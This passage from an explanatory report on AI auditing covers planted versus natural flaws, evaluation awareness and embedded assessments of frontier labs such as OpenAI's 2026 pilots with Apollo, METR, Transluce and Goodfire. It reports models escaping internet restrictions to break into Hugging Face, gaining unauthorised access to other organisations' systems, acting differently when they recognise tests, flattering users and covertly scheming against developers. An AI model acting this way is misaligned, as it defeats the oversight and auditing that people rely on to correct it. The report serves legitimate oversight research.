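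Most of these shifts are small, and they affect a model's statements about itself more than its actions. The researchers also scaled up only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Judging whether transcripts showed cheating, a task with clearer right answers, had shown none. Still, many safety tests use invented people and companies and could miss behaviour that depends on a real name. Auditors who introduce themselves honestly may also change a model's answers. When Zhong and colleagues described a user as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence also fell, and for some of these invented users it reasoned about being evaluated in 48% of its answers.

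One remedy is to make tests resemble real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code. This raised their measure of how well its conversations passed for real ones from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the artificial tests had apparently not hidden much cheating in this case.

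### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Almost every success rate above comes from tests on flaws that researchers planted, which are probably easier to find in some ways than natural ones. AuditBench cites evidence that a short round of training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops throughout training may be more spread out. The model in the original game had also been trained on documents that described its goal. Anthropic points out that the data responsible for a natural flaw may be extremely rare, or that there may be no specific data responsible for it.

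Planted flaws can also be harder to find than ones that arise on their own. Researchers trained most of these models not to confess, sometimes against the methods that auditors use, but nobody gave that training to the early Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian. Planted flaws can be realistic too. Sheshadri and colleagues defend the choice of goal in the original game by arguing that ordinary models already exploit their reward models, for example by flattering users.

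The natural cases, such as the faulty translations behind the Russian replies, show that internal tools can lead to real discoveries. But nobody knows how many natural flaws the same audits missed, so auditors need planted flaws to measure a success rate. That rate depends heavily on how the flaws were planted. Averaged over all tools in AuditBench, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and the milder concealment method, and 22.2% of the time on models trained with conversations and the stronger method. Since nobody knows which kind of model is closer to a future model with real flaws, AuditBench recommends testing every new tool on both.

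## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Outside evaluators of commercial models have usually lacked access to the training data, like the team that lost the auditing game. They queried a nearly finished model over the internet and learned little about how the developer had trained it or was already using it.

In 2026 a few evaluators began to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. Independent evaluators get access much like an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and they typically work in its offices. Inspectors of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already work this way. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November, and by early December one of them had publicly complained about how little it could see.

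### What a test of the finished model misses

Since the launch of GPT-4, outside groups have tested early checkpoints of OpenAI's models before release, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. For GPT-5, the groups each used their own methods to test for deception, hacking ability and skill at planning laboratory work, among other things. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar test of GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage in July 2026.

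Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests just before release are not enough. Some of the most severe harm could come from a model that a company uses internally long before releasing it to the public. Much also depends on the procedures around a model, such as how the company responds when the model behaves worryingly. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

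Events in the summer of 2026 supported the first two reasons. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally got past the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability, because the test environments were misconfigured. In August the press reported a similar case at Meta. Even a perfect examination of the final product would not have prevented these incidents, because the harm came earlier.

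This is a strong argument for looking earlier and more widely, but it doesn't by itself show that evaluators have to work on site. Charnock and colleagues accept that, in theory, evaluators could work remotely with the same access as a remote employee. A developer could also build them a copy of its internal set-up, but they would have trouble checking that the copy was accurate, and the developer would have to update it whenever its models got new tools and permissions. Working on site also makes it easier to question the engineers who run a system and to follow up an unexpected answer.

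### The first assessors on site

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment in which outsiders had some of the access that company staff have. The participating companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models and let it read the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. It then published a report on all of them, after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose.

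In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. They asked OpenAI how it had compiled the data they were analysing and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

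But even in the company's offices, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

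Employees of the same company can have very different levels of access, so Charnock and colleagues define "employee-like" access by comparison with that of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior researchers working on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Under this definition, the company should also give evaluators anything else they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them.

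Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement with outside assessors. But the best-documented outside assessment at Anthropic is still METR's, which involved one person for three weeks, six months before the pledge.

Apollo Research welcomed the pledges and set out its own criteria at the end of the month in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The group warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. It proposed building each evaluation around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or disprove.

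### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names as partners Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for most of them. The table combines these with Transluce's own account.

| Organisation | Question | What it can see |
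|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring records, researchers |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing checks miss? | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and testing, records of misbehaviour that monitors picked up |
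| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a program rewards the model for good results.)

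Of these four different kinds of work, Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit, because it starts from four claims that can serve as criteria. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that every developer must be able to make these claims with confidence to continue safely. The claims are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that its reasoning would reveal any attempt.

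METR has no such list. It sets its own priorities and searches for failures within the run that OpenAI selected. This approach suits a problem nobody has described yet, but readers will find it harder to say whether OpenAI passed. Transluce will mainly examine OpenAI's tests rather than the models, much as the Northeastern team examined how pymetrics checked its hiring models for bias.

Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, but it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it doesn't give outsiders an independent judgement of OpenAI.

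The scale also varies. Apollo planned to send six people for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if they work full time, compared with three person-weeks for METR's pilot at Anthropic. METR's first assessment covers one training run. OpenAI has also agreed in outline to let METR test its monitoring of internal agents again.

### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. The table compares that agreement with what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

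| Condition | Recommendation | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Further access | Granted unless the company gives a specific reason | OpenAI decides each request |
| Public reporting | Detailed reports at least every three months | One final report |
| Redaction | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
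| Unresolved concerns | The board or another oversight body, and later a government body | OpenAI executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

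The assessors can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also run some of their own tests on these models and read many transcripts from earlier training and testing. The documents available to them include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for some purpose. In the terms used for earlier audits, the assessors have grey-box access to the models and a good deal of outside-the-box access. Transluce does not list any access to weights or activations.

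Raw reasoning should help the assessors tell a mistake from deception. If a model reports a wrong figure, its answer alone may not show whether it misread a table or had the right figure and hid it. But a model's reasoning doesn't include everything that affects its answers, as Transluce's own study of user identity showed.

The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. Suppose Transluce collects 100 transcripts in which a released model deceived someone and 100 in which an internal model did, and OpenAI's tests flag 90 from the released model and 60 from the internal one. The public report could include only the first result, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the tests work well. Transluce may say publicly that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but the reader still wouldn't know whether the missing result was better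 or worse.

This restriction is awkward for an embedded assessment, because the risk from models in internal use is a main reason to have assessors inside a company. OpenAI understandably wants to keep unreleased products secret, but it could do so by withholding a model's name and abilities while allowing a sentence on whether the tests worked. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its members will be able to act on the missing 60, but the public won't know whether they did.

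Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It will report which requests OpenAI approved and declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### Publishing what employees say

Talking with staff is one of the main advantages of being on site. An engineer can explain in five minutes why a training record has a gap, which an outsider might never work out from the record. Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish information that depends on such conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

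Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that for one week a faulty scoring program rewarded a model for hiding its errors. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said. To publish the finding, Apollo would have to get the evidence itself, for example from that week's training data.

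This rule is defensible because an engineer can be wrong or half-remember an event, and staff may speak more freely if a casual remark can't end up in a public report. An auditor should want a document behind an important finding anyway. But the rule makes access to records much more important, since without them Apollo needs the company's agreement to publish what it has heard.

OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. The Northeastern team audited pymetrics under a similar contract, but with far less confidential material. Almost everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public, so readers may often have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

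OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo calls this kind of disclosure "meta-transparency". It stops a company from presenting a restricted assessment as a complete one, but it cannot replace missing evidence.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

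Outside researchers criticised the programme almost as soon as OpenAI announced it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought it fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge and noted that the announcement did not mention it.

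In early December the argument moved to whether OpenAI was honouring even the November terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment's scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

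Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo in a memo quoted by Faisal, writing that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

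Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the scope, because neither side has published the full agreement or said exactly which records are in dispute. OpenAI's wording partly supports both sides. For the first stage of the assessment, the company offered "models and training checkpoints", in the plural, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with access to only one part of one model's training. But it offered only "selected" models, so OpenAI kept control over which ones. Chen's word "initial" also suggests that more access might follow.

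Nightingale's claim that the narrower scope would not be enough is easier to judge. Training usually goes through several stages, and in any of them a model could learn to deceive its developers. If one stage out of ten had a faulty reward, an assessor who saw one stage chosen at random would have a 10% chance of seeing that stage. Records of a single stage could support a finding that this stage was sound, but not that training as a whole never rewarded subversion.

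Checking the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use requires different records. Suppose one internal session in 10,000 contains an attempt, and Apollo would recognise it on reading the transcript. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would include at least one attempt only about 10% of the time, while a sample of 30,000 would include one about 95% of the time. Even 30,000 clean sessions would show only that attempts are rare. The calculation assumes random sampling, so it would not apply if OpenAI picked the sessions. *Gender Shades* could not show how a classifier would do on customers' phone pictures for the same reason.

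If Apollo had only a narrow set of records, it could still try to provoke subversion in the models it can query and check whether their reasoning remains readable, but it could not fairly report a verdict on all four claims.

According to Faisal, OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that companies can keep themselves safe by bringing in groups such as Apollo. The dispute therefore affects more than one report, because if a company can decide how much outside assessors see after they have agreed to take part, their presence is a much weaker argument against government inspection.

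### Security and trade secrets

OpenAI and its competitors have good reasons to limit access. An attacker who stole a model's weights could use the model without its safety controls, and competitors could benefit from learning how a company trains its models.

Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site carries less risk of theft than giving outsiders equally deep access over the internet. Remote evaluators need credentials, and stolen credentials are one of the most common ways attackers get into an organisation. On site, the company can provide its own devices, escort visitors and keep sensitive material in a secure room. Other fields have similar arrangements. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable office and read-only access to a bank's systems. In American patent cases, the opposing side's experts read secret source code on a secured computer and can't take copies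 away.

The risk to trade secrets is different because visitors also learn things that nobody wrote down, such as how engineers approach a difficult problem, and may overhear conversations about unrelated projects. Searching laptops at the door doesn't remove what someone has learned. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting access to what the assessment requires, keeping assessors away from unrelated work, and barring them from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. They note that assessors barred this way could be less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

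Some of these precautions would also make the assessment worse. Charnock and colleagues mention, as a risk to the developer, that employees might tell visitors about concerns they had not raised with management. For the public, this is one of the best reasons to send visitors. An assessor who always has an escort and sees only one corridor will hear fewer of these concerns, as well as fewer trade secrets.

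Companies also fear that inviting assessors could create legal evidence against them. After a data breach at Capital One, a US bank, a court ordered it to hand over its security consultant's report. Rivals that invite no assessors avoid this risk, and Charnock and colleagues worry that this could discourage well-meaning companies as long as assessments are voluntary.

One protection they mention is an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This could easily defeat the purpose of the assessments. If ten companies hosted assessors, four got bad results and all four withdrew, the public would see only the six favourable reports. New York's published audits of hiring software had a similar weakness. If companies won't take part without an exit clause, the assessors should at least be free to announce that a company has withdrawn.

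### Assessors who depend on the company

Assessors who spend months in a company's office may come to share its assumptions, or begin to see the staff as colleagues whose work they'd rather not criticise. Being paid by the company adds to the problem. Transluce has refused payment, but it still has reasons to be lenient because it needs OpenAI's approval for its staff, depends on OpenAI for each new piece of access, and hopes to return for the larger assessment in 2027.

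The other partners also have ties to OpenAI. Apollo helped OpenAI test training methods meant to prevent scheming, so it may now examine models trained with methods it helped to study. This gives it useful experience, but also some stake in those methods. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may show independence, but it is still unusual for an assessor's host to have considered buying it at such a price.

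Charnock and colleagues treat evaluator independence as one of the terms to agree in advance, and they cite cooling-off periods from banking and auditing. Senior US bank examiners may not accept pay from a bank for a year after supervising it, and senior auditors face a similar limit on taking top financial jobs at a client. The paper presents these rules mainly as ways to protect secrets, but they seem better suited to preventing favouritism, because they stop inspectors from hoping for a job at the organisation they inspect. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

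The assessors' behaviour so far does not suggest that OpenAI has won them over. Transluce stated the limits of its access before its staff arrived, and Apollo complained less than three weeks after the announcement. Both groups have good reputations to protect and other ways to do research, so they can more easily risk annoying their host. The pressure to please the host may be greater on a smaller organisation that depends on a single company, or on any group after several years of successful visits. Using several assessors at once also discourages leniency, because another group may contradict a lenient report.

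### Minimum conditions and assurance levels

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set some conditions for assessors' work that don't have to be negotiated each time. Its standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other assessors do the same, readers will be able to compare how freely each one worked.

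According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce separates security vulnerabilities from flaws in behaviour. Security vulnerabilities include reproducible weaknesses that criminals could soon exploit and that the developer could fix, and Transluce tells the developer about these before telling the public. Most of what it studies is flaws in behaviour, such as a model's tendency to mislead its users.

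A common argument for secrecy applies mainly to security flaws. If publishing a flaw would help someone break into a system, it makes sense to wait a week so the company can repair it first. There is less reason to delay a finding that a model flatters people, because attackers would gain little from it and users would benefit from knowing.

A report can follow good disclosure rules and still rest on weak evidence. Brundage and colleagues grade the evidence separately, using four assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors mostly take the company's word. The November pilots rank somewhat higher because the assessors can check statements against transcripts and checkpoints. But OpenAI still selects the models and decides on further requests, and Apollo may need OpenAI's attestation to publish what staff say. The assessors would therefore have difficulty noticing if OpenAI were deceiving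 anyone, though none of this suggests that it is.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access partly because internal systems change quickly. An assessor who leaves after six weeks can't check whether a repair worked, or whether the next model has the same fault. They also want developers to publish a response saying which recommendations they will adopt, and to report on progress. Their plan needs more skilled people than the field has. The few qualified organisations may have to move staff from pre-release testing, which would weaken existing checks.

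### State laws and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. The developers must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

This gives auditors a legal criterion and a regular schedule, neither of which the November pilots have. It also lets the company hire its own auditor, as New York's law on hiring software and the European Union's Digital Services Act do. A compliance audit addresses a narrower question than Apollo's. A company could faithfully follow its published framework and still have models that had learned to deceive their developers in a way the framework did not anticipate.

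California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly, requiring frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer writes this summary itself, but Charnock and colleagues suggest an embedded assessment could supply some of the evidence for it. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

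At the federal level, OpenAI has relied on a voluntary commitment it made under an accord with the White House. Mowshowitz reports that the company presented the November agreements as fulfilling that commitment, and he finds this plausible. The programme could therefore satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's September pledge. Unlike the duties in Illinois, that pledge has no regulator to enforce it. For now, the main pressure on OpenAI to widen Apollo's access comes from Apollo's right to describe publicly what it was not allowed to see.
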